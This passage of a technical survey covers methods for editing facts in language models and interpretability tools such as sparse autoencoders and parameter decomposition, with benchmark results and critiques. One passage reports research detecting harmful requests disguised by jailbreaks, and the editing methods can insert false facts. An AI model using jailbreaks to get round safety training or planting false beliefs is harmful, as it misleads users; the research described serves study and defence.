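After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J does no better than chance on any of the three tests. MEMIT's results depend heavily on the model and on how the edits are applied. It stored 10,000 facts in GPT-J in one batch, but did badly on Llama 3 when Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits in sequence. In the same sequential test on GPT-J, it still reached 98.6% efficacy. AlphaEdit does much better than MEMIT on Llama 3, but locality still fell by more than 20 points.

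The texts that edited models write reveal more than their scores. Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a medical researcher. The edit carried over into the model's free writing, which included made-up claims that Curie had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. The change didn't spread to Robert Millikan, another physicist, as it did with some competing methods. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted facts than those from a restricted form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

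The locality scores also have problems. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions. Its answers matched the official ones on only about 33%. On the rest, where the model had no correct knowledge to preserve, it still scored 37.6% by the usual measure. That measure supplies the earlier words of the official answer and checks each next word, so a model given "Massachusetts" can predict "Institute of Technology" without any knowledge of the question's subject.

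CounterFact's comparison has the opposite weakness. A model can pass it even if its answers have changed a lot, as long as they haven't moved toward the one new answer the test checks for. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's full set of output probabilities before and after the edit. That seems right, since locality is about what the edit changed, whether or not the model was correct before the edit.

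### Inside an edited model

ROME's formula gives the change to one matrix but not its effect on the rest of the network. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B before and after editing. For each attention layer and MLP layer, they measured how much its output raised or lowered the log-probability of the new answer and of the old one at the last token of the prompt. They tested ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and putting the new fact in the prompt, with about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each method.

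All four methods produced a similar pattern. Attention in the middle and late layers was mainly responsible for promoting the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. The MLP layers also promoted the new answer somewhat in Llama 2, but very little in GPT-2 XL.

This fits the account of recall in stages, even though ROME doesn't change the attention weights. The edited MLP writes the new value at "Shipping", and the unchanged attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. Suppression of the old answer is harder to interpret, because a fall in a layer's support for "Anna Berg" could mean that the layer now suppresses the name or only that it has stopped promoting it.

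Cao and colleagues also changed activations directly while the model ran, because measurements of this kind don't prove that attention causes the new answer. Adjusting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer in 98% of cases, compared with 3% for MLP outputs in the same layers. They made these adjustments at the end of the prompt, so the result is good evidence about that position, but it doesn't show that MLP layers are unimportant at the subject's name, where ROME makes its edit.

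The edits were also fragile. After a successful ROME edit, GPT-2 XL kept the new answer only 36% of the time when further text in the prompt disputed it, and 7% when that text also restated the old fact. Perhaps the old answer was still available elsewhere in the network. But the model might also abandon a fact learned in training when the prompt disputes it, so the result is only weak evidence that edited facts differ from trained ones.

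### Does it help to know where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues thought ROME's success confirmed their causal tracing, because edits generalized best, on average, in about the layers that tracing had highlighted. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strong.

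The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explained was probably the failure of the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its failure with erasure is the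 most surprising, since a fact's location ought to matter most when the goal is to remove it.

Hase and colleagues still see some use for tracing. For example, it correctly identified the last subject token as the place to edit. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

ROME's formula helps explain this. It makes W send k to v whatever W contained before, so the old fact need not have been stored there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how such an edit can succeed in the wrong place. Because an MLP layer is about four times as wide as the residual stream, W maps at least three-quarters of the dimensions of activation space to zero. Activations along those directions can differ between "Halden" and its competitors without affecting the output. Other directions could change the answer but normally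 stay the same from one subject to the next. An intervention that links the two kinds of direction uses the first to distinguish Halden from its competitors and the second to produce the new name, which creates a pathway that the model wasn't using.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location, using methods adapted from those that train models to behave well. In their example, the best edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behavior. This seems right for edits that are optimized to succeed, including ROME's value vector.

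Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, looked for a better way to choose the layer. Using a variant of ROME, they compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with editing each fact at its own best layer. On CounterFact, the fixed layer succeeded 98.7% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 100% in Gemma 3 12B, a newer Google model, while choosing the best layer for each fact gave 100% in both. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and the best layer for each fact 89.0%. The layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 68.9%. Datta and colleagues find the fixed layer from gradients for the old and new answers on a sample of other facts, without any trial edits. Their results support Hase and colleagues, since the best layer to edit seems to depend mostly on the model and only slightly on the fact.

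Even across whole models, the link between tracing and editing success is unreliable. In the diffusion language models that Park and Jo studied, average tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of LLaDA. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded.

One possible reason is that tracing follows the old answer, while an edit has to promote a new one. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues tracked both answers through the layers of LLaMA 7B on 10,000 prompts. The middle layers raised the probability of both, apparently because attention gathers every answer that suits the relation. The two answers diverged in the low layers at the subject's name and again in the high layers at the end of the prompt. They therefore edited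 both regions, and their method did better than its competitors in every setting they tried. Some of the gain may come from having more weights to change.

The choice of which weights to edit may matter more for preserving other facts than for making the edit succeed. *Precise Localization of Memories* ranks neurons by how much each contributes to the old answer at the end of the prompt, then changes only the output vectors of the highest-ranked ones. Its locality tests check whether other facts about the same subject stay unchanged, which is a weakness of edits whose key encodes only the subject. On one of these tests, in GPT-J, ROME scored 37%, MEMIT 53% and the neuron-level method 84%. All three made nearly every requested edit, but the neuron-level method made the model's writing more repetitive than ROME or MEMIT did.

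## What goes wrong when facts are edited?

A model edited to name Tomas Lind instead of Anna Berg as head of Halden Shipping may still give Berg's birthplace when someone asks where the head of Halden was born. An edit can also change facts that should stay the same, or lose its effect when the prompt mentions the old answer. A long series of edits can ruin the model.

### Consequences that don't follow

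To answer the birthplace question, the model has to work out who runs Halden, then where that person was born. ROME searches for a new value vector that makes the model continue one sentence with "Tomas Lind", but the search doesn't require that the model be able to use the vector to look up a further fact. In tests with MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two question sets from 2023, edited models often answered such questions inconsistently with the new fact.

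In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After a single ROME edit, the model gave the new answer to 36% of the edited questions but correctly answered only 18% of the questions about consequences. AlphaEdit scored 43% and 9%. The unedited model scored 4% on consequences. A simple retrieval system, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scored 85% and 42%. Since the model missed more than half of the consequences even with the fact in the prompt, weight editing can't be the only reason for the failures.

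Reasoning could also undo an edit. In some cases that Ren and colleagues examined, the model produced the right next word, then returned to the old fact as it reasoned or made up a plausible explanation.

### Which beliefs should change?

Scoring ripple effects requires a list of the answers that should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that nobody knows how to write that list in general. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The classical theory, from 1985, requires the agent to stay consistent and to drop the beliefs that explain least. Philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing which beliefs to give up, but none is generally accepted.

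Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, and there is no agreed way to assign a probability to each one. Ordinary edits raise the same difficulty. An edit to the fact that the British prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street may specify only that this is no longer true, and not where the prime minister lives instead.

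The right conclusion from an edit also depends on what the model already believes. If every raven seen so far was black and only one object in the world remains unobserved, learning that this object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that took a model's background beliefs into account when judging its behavior after an edit. Edits also come without a source or an explanation. The edit "The Space Needle is in London" doesn't indicate whether the tower moved or the earlier records were wrong.

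Some of the twelve problems they list concern the models rather than the edits. A model that imitates many authors may express different beliefs in different contexts, so it is unclear whose beliefs an edit should change. If a model is more like a database, people could be responsible for entering each consequence of a change as a separate edit. A missing consequence would then be the editor's omission rather than a fault in the method.

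To get a definite standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a transformer on them from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have. The transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these. The objection therefore only partly defends editing methods, because they fall short even where the right consequences are known. It also doesn't affect the easy cases, since on any theory the birthplace of the head of Halden is now Lind's birthplace.

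### Edits that spread too far

The opposite failure is over-generalization, where an edit also changes unrelated facts. In an example from *Relation Also Knows*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, ROME changes the German footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British. The model then also gives British answers to questions about his wife and other relationships.

ROME's key identifies only the subject, so the edit applies whichever relation the sentence is about. To find a better position for the edit, the researchers repeated causal tracing, this time adding noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject. The last word of the relation mattered most. At that word, the MLP layers gather possible answers, such as names of countries, up to the middle-to-late layers.

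An edit at that position can take the relation into account, but it can also change other people's citizenship, because the vectors for "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and for the same words after another name are similar. The researchers added a term that pushes these vectors apart. On a new test of other facts about the edited subject, their method beat earlier locate-then-edit methods by more than 30%, and stayed competitive on the usual tests. They tried it only on single edits.

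### The old answer comes back

An edit can also succeed when the question is asked alone but fail when other text comes before it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They edited models to replace an answer such as "Joe Biden", then put one of three things before the question: the old answer repeated, a Wikipedia summary about it, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

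After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to every plain question. The old answer returned in 73% of cases when the prompt began with the Wikipedia summary, 68% when it began with the old answer repeated, and 35% when it began with the question. For ROME, the figures were 55%, 62% and 38%. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the researchers built the test set from cases that had already shown the failure. But they show that an editing method can get a perfect efficacy score and still fail in this way.

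To find where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues ran an edited model with and without the extra text and copied activations from one run into the other. At the end of the subject's name, the extra text weakened the new answer in the early layers but did little to strengthen the old one. At the end of the prompt, certain attention heads in the later layers added the old answer back. ROME and AlphaEdit change only MLP weights, so they leave those heads unchanged. One would expect this if a model recalls a fact along several paths and an edit overrides only some of them.

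### Long runs of edits

Repeated editing can quickly destroy a model's ability to reason. Ren and colleagues found that ten ROME edits lowered the DeepSeek model's average score on reasoning tests by less than 3 points. After 100 edits, the score was close to zero.

They trace the damage to the shape of the network's internal representations. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations vary about 128 million times as much in the widest direction as in the narrowest. If σ measures the total variation along some direction over n inputs, and an edit shifts the activations by c along it, the shift relative to normal is

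R = √n |c| / σ

A shift that is trivial in a wide direction can be overwhelming in a narrow one. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the narrow directions carry important information. To show that the distortion matters, they report that it rose as reliability fell, with a correlation of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But distortion and damage both tend to build up over successive edits, so they would probably be correlated anyway. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20 and not statistically significant.

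Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, have a simpler explanation, which is that the weights themselves grow. Suppose that no correction is longer than a, no key is longer than b, and the keys vary by at least c on average in every direction. Then the worst case after t edits depends on how the method treats earlier ones:

- MEMIT, applied one edit at a time, ignores earlier edits. Each edit can add a fixed amount, so the total can grow in proportion to t.
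- Methods such as AlphaEdit protect the keys of earlier edits. Edit number t can add at most ab/(ct), so the total grows no faster than (ab/c)(1 + log t).
- If one calculation covers all the edits together, the corrections sum to at most abt, and the method divides them by at least ct. The total change is at most ab/c, however many edits there are.

Calculating everything together seems to rule out edits that arrive one by one, but the researchers show that it doesn't. In simplified form, their rule for adding an edit with key k and value v is

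new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where A sums the products kkᵀ for ordinary text and for every edit so far, including the new one. The correction v − Wk allows for whatever earlier edits have already done to the output for that key. The result is exactly what a single joint calculation would have given, provided that the engineer takes the keys and values from a saved copy of the original model. The guarantee covers edits to one layer, or to several layers treated independently.

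In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. With the new rule, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91% of the edited CounterFact questions after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after the first thousand edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. The rule prevented collapse but did not keep the edits local, since locality was 11.3% after the first thousand edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

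### Tests that flattered the methods

Many of these failures went unnoticed because the usual tests were too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Editing papers typically reported success rates of about 96%, but in this test six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B with one edit at a time.

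The researchers then changed the test conditions one by one for Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 of the questions. The table shows success rates in percent, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, with the correct earlier words of the answer supplied | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
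| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The best-known flaw in earlier tests is teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct earlier words, but the biggest drop comes in the last row. Earlier tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever the model wrote next. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. That model had in a sense learned the fact, so the last row partly measures whether models stop after the answer, not just whether they stored it, though the distinction hardly matters to anyone using the model.

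*The Mirage of Model Editing* also tested 1,000 edits in a row under the stricter conditions. Across three models, fine-tuning scored about 40% on average and the other methods about 3%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise makes free generation a core test, because existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but much worse without it after large weight changes.

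Locality scores have been unreliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Liu and colleagues found that a model can earn credit on zsRE and CounterFact for knowledge it never had. They also found that correct answers can be marked wrong. On zsRE questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, an exact comparison with the official answers gave it a score of 0.5%, because "MIT", for example, doesn't match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The usual scores also changed only slightly when the researchers strengthened the part of an editing method that protects other facts.

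The problem appears even in work that sets out to test editing realistically. Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the unedited model, so an unedited model should score 100%, but their unedited DeepSeek model scored 15.5%. Their scores must measure something else, probably agreement with official answers. This makes AlphaEdit's 8.4% locality on Llama 3.1 in their study hard to interpret without the score for unedited Llama 3.1.

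### Fine-tuning as a rival

Specialized editing methods were meant to improve on fine-tuning, which most editing papers treat as a weak baseline. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that those papers ran fine-tuning badly, training the model on each fact until it had learned it before moving to the next, so that later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole set of facts several times. Making only this change raised the success rate of a common fine-tuning baseline in Mistral 7B from 41% to 100% on the zsRE benchmark.

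Averaging the updates over many facts at a time reduced the damage to general abilities. The researchers tried fine-tuning 160 places in Llama 3 8B and found that nearly any part of any layer could learn the new facts. The location had more effect on how well the model handled reworded questions and kept its general ability. Their final method usually changes one MLP matrix. After 3,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer 99% of the time in free generation, compared with 67% for the best specialized method. Each edit took 0.27 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for AlphaEdit. They also made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights. It gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

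When facts arrive one at a time, the method has to retrain on the whole accumulated set for each new fact. At 0.27 seconds per fact, retraining on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes. The engineer can retrain less often by saving up facts and adding them in groups.

More seriously, the main comparison has no locality score. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) reran the method and measured locality as agreement with the model's predictions before editing. The table gives their results, in percent, for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

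| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| Improved fine-tuning | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

Improved fine-tuning taught the model almost every new fact, but it also changed almost every prediction that should have stayed the same. It did better on zsRE, where 51% of those predictions stayed the same (the locality score). Jeong and colleagues also found a large loss of general ability on CounterFact, where Yang and colleagues had found almost none. The efficacy and generalization figures are probably too high because they come from teacher forcing, though Jeong and colleagues report similar behavior in free generation.

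KLOD is fine-tuning with a different objective. Standard fine-tuning pushes the probability of the new answer toward 100%, regardless of how this changes the relative probabilities of other words. KLOD stops pushing once each word of the new answer reaches 85%. It also penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all other words and in the model's predictions earlier in the prompt. Without the penalty on other words, locality fell from 45% to 9%.

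Fine-tuning is therefore at least as good as specialized editing at inserting facts. Preserving the model's other behavior requires additional techniques, and even KLOD changed more than half of the predictions it should have preserved. Raising its stopping point from 85% to nearly 100% improved generalization to 62% but cut locality to 19%.

### Deciding when an edit applies

This trade-off arises because an edit has to take effect on rewordings of its question but not on similar questions about something else. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) separates the "write", which is the content an edit adds, from the "address", which determines which activations receive it. ALOE trains the address, whereas in ROME it is a by-product of the formula.

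Each edit i gets an address vector v_i, a threshold τ_i, a steepness α_i and a write vector u_i. For an activation vector h, scaled to length 1, the edited layer computes

gate_i = φ(α_i(v_i · h − τ_i))

and adds gate_i times u_i to its normal output. The function φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is exactly zero for weak matches, so an edit that doesn't apply contributes nothing. To train the address for Lind's appointment, an engineer would supply rewordings of the question, unrelated prompts and, as the hardest examples, other questions about Halden. ALOE then adjusts the addresses on activations from text the model generates itself. Without that step, efficacy was 55 points lower.

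In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also try to make edits selective, but without changing the original weights. They use a sparse transcoder, a second network that reproduces an MLP layer's output from a few active features, to find the features behind an old answer. When a later prompt activates a similar set of features, SCAN adds the edit while the model runs. They report that general knowledge and mathematics scores held up after 3,000 edits.

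Li and colleagues compared ALOE with earlier methods on runs of 839 to 1,301 edits. ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact in two Llama models, with MEMIT's falling to 5.6% in Llama 2 7B. But the collapse depends on the model as well as the method. Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 98% of the edited CounterFact questions after editing with ROME and 86% after editing with MEMIT, though ROME's locality was 20% or less.

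ALOE's efficacy was at least 95.5% and its locality at least 98.1% for every model and dataset. It did worse on reworded questions, scoring between 22% and 47%. AlphaEdit scored 81% on reworded CounterFact questions in Llama 3.1 8B, but its locality was 33%. ALOE does worse on rewordings because most of them never trigger the edit. In the same model, its average gate value was 0.86 for the original questions and 0.06 for reworded ones. ALOE's layer also grows with every edit, because each fact needs a new address and a new write vector.

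## Into what parts can a network be taken apart?

Engineers can change only what they can identify in a network. ROME identifies a subject by its activation pattern, so editing a footballer's citizenship can also change other facts about him. To change only the link between Halden Shipping and its chief executive, or to remove a habit such as flattery, an engineer would need to find a part of the network that corresponds to that link or habit. Whole layers are too coarse, and single neurons often have no single meaning.

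Researchers have therefore looked for better parts in both the activations, where a change lasts for one run, and the weights, where a change is permanent.

### More concepts than neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes this as typical of language models. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, called features.

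Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent three features. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0),  b = (−0.5, 0.87),  c = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer checks for a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. When only a is present, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only a registers. When a and b are both present, each scores 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel out and each scores 0. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since a sentence touches on very few of the things a model represents.

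Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. If an engineer tries to delete b by holding the second neuron at zero, b and c both become (−0.5, 0) and can no longer be distinguished. Deleting the direction b works better, but it still lowers the scores for a and c from 1 to 0.75. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so most pairs of features can overlap far less, but there are far more features to disturb.

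### Learning a dictionary of features

Nobody knows a network's features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to learn them from examples of the first network's activations. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to minimize

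‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalizes using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between these two penalties. The columns of D have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the sum just by making them longer. Some versions drop the sum and keep only the largest few entries of f.

People or language models then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. To edit through a feature, an engineer raises or lowers its entry in f and adds the resulting difference to the model's activations, which is a form of steering. The engineer has to choose how large a change to make, and the side effects depend on what else overlaps with the feature's direction.

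A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a few active features, so it can stand in for the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features.

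Replacing Claude's MLP layers with the transcoder gives an approximate copy of Claude. To make the copy match the original on a particular prompt, the researchers reuse the original's attention patterns and add "error nodes", which correct the transcoder's errors. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the connections are these contributions. The researchers delete the weak connections and group related features by hand.

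### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could work out the state and then look up the capital. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital-promoting features promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't go through the Texas features.

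Because the graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's account on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features, left the capital-promoting features largely unchanged and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-promoting group made the model continue with words that aren't capitals.

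They then replaced the intermediate step with California, using features from the graph for the same sentence about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". Some similar swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

An engineer can therefore use these features to change an answer predictably. But the swap needed whole groups of features that people had assembled by hand, and it didn't change the stored facts about Dallas and Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

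Automatic grouping gives messier results. *ADAG* (2026) describes a graph for almost the same question in Llama 3.1 8B, in which many groups hardly affect the answer. Steering one labeled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5%. Steering "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Steering "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%, so "Austin" remained the most likely answer even though the group had the right label. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports an average "replacement" score of 0.53 for simplified graphs of two questions about capitals, so only about half of the influence on the answer ran through readable features rather than error nodes.

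### The case against dictionaries

Replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's imperfect reconstruction of them makes the model worse. One way to express the damage is to find the point in training when the original model was equally bad. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

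This measure makes small errors look large, because the last part of training improves predictions only slightly. In a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, an increase in average prediction error from 2.71 to 2.72 was equivalent to losing 18% of the training. But the missing part matters for editing, because it could contain what the engineer wants to change.

The features also depend on how the dictionary was made. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers learn partly different features from the same activations. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones, so an engineer who could turn off flattery with one feature in a small dictionary might have to find a dozen in a large one. A dictionary is therefore probably not a simple list of the concepts the network uses.

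In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after testing them on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the detector's training data. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

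Instead, an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders.

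Defenders reply that this is the wrong kind of test, because an autoencoder needs no labels and can find concepts nobody was looking for, while a probe needs labeled examples of a known concept. Smith and colleagues partly agree. Their autoencoders revealed that some of their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they expect the method to remain useful for investigating unexplained failures. They also note that it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training could fix. Der, Kamath and Thompson, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, still call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

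The reply is convincing for exploration but less so for editing, because an engineer who wants to edit a network has usually already decided what to change and can collect examples of it.

### Splitting the weights instead

Even a perfect dictionary would describe the activations, and an engineer would still have to work out which weights to change. Parameter decomposition starts with the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder Δ:

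W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece has the same form as a ROME edit. It measures how much of the pattern v is in the incoming activations and adds that much of u to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap as features do in superposition.

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which the network needs few pieces for any one input. A helper network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1 and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while the method may keep, weaken or remove a piece with importance 0. A penalty on the total importance keeps the number of necessary pieces small.

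The predictions have to stay the same under every combination of these changes. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for "Paris" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly idle pieces together would not reveal their effect. Removing only one would change the score by 5. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that tries combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, also search for the combinations that change the predictions most.

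The researchers applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, decomposing the 28 million outside the embedding matrix. The method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available pieces did not increase the number in use, so these pieces don't split as dictionary features do. But with only the important pieces running, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. That is close to the GPT-4 figure, although here the pieces replaced every layer rather than one. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the model completely.

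Their analysis of "The princess lost her crown" shows that a short explanation can seem complete when it isn't. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Six pieces are enough to raise this to 90%. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to "lost". But with the worst combination of the other pieces switched on, the probability falls below 0.05%. In the same test, a graph of 150 pieces kept the probability at 44%. The same problem probably affects many small circuits that researchers have found by keeping only the parts that seem to matter.

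Since the pieces are made of weights, an engineer can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output vector, u, with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA harmed the model's predictions of the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but harmed its predictions of text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA did less harm to both. The researchers had also picked an easy case, because the model had several pieces that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons.

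The largest model that researchers have taken apart with parameter decomposition appears to be a 12-layer one with 85 million weights outside the embedding matrix, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, saved computation by decomposing only the parts that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in the remainder. They chose two common snippets of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd".

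The method found 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to either line erased that line's completion with almost no effect on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey then exchanged the u vectors within each of two pairs of pieces, adjusting their strength but leaving the v vectors unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside longer programs. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated places. Training had not prepared the pieces for this exchange, so its success is good evidence that they correspond to something real in the network.

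This is the closest any of these methods comes to overwriting a cell in a database. But the two completions are short, memorized sequences, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder to edit. The method may find only some of the redundant ways a network performs a task, which is a serious concern for facts that a model recalls along several paths. Many pieces also serve more than one purpose. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed everything a four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, into 1,638 pieces, but they could not simply remove them all because many were also active on other text.

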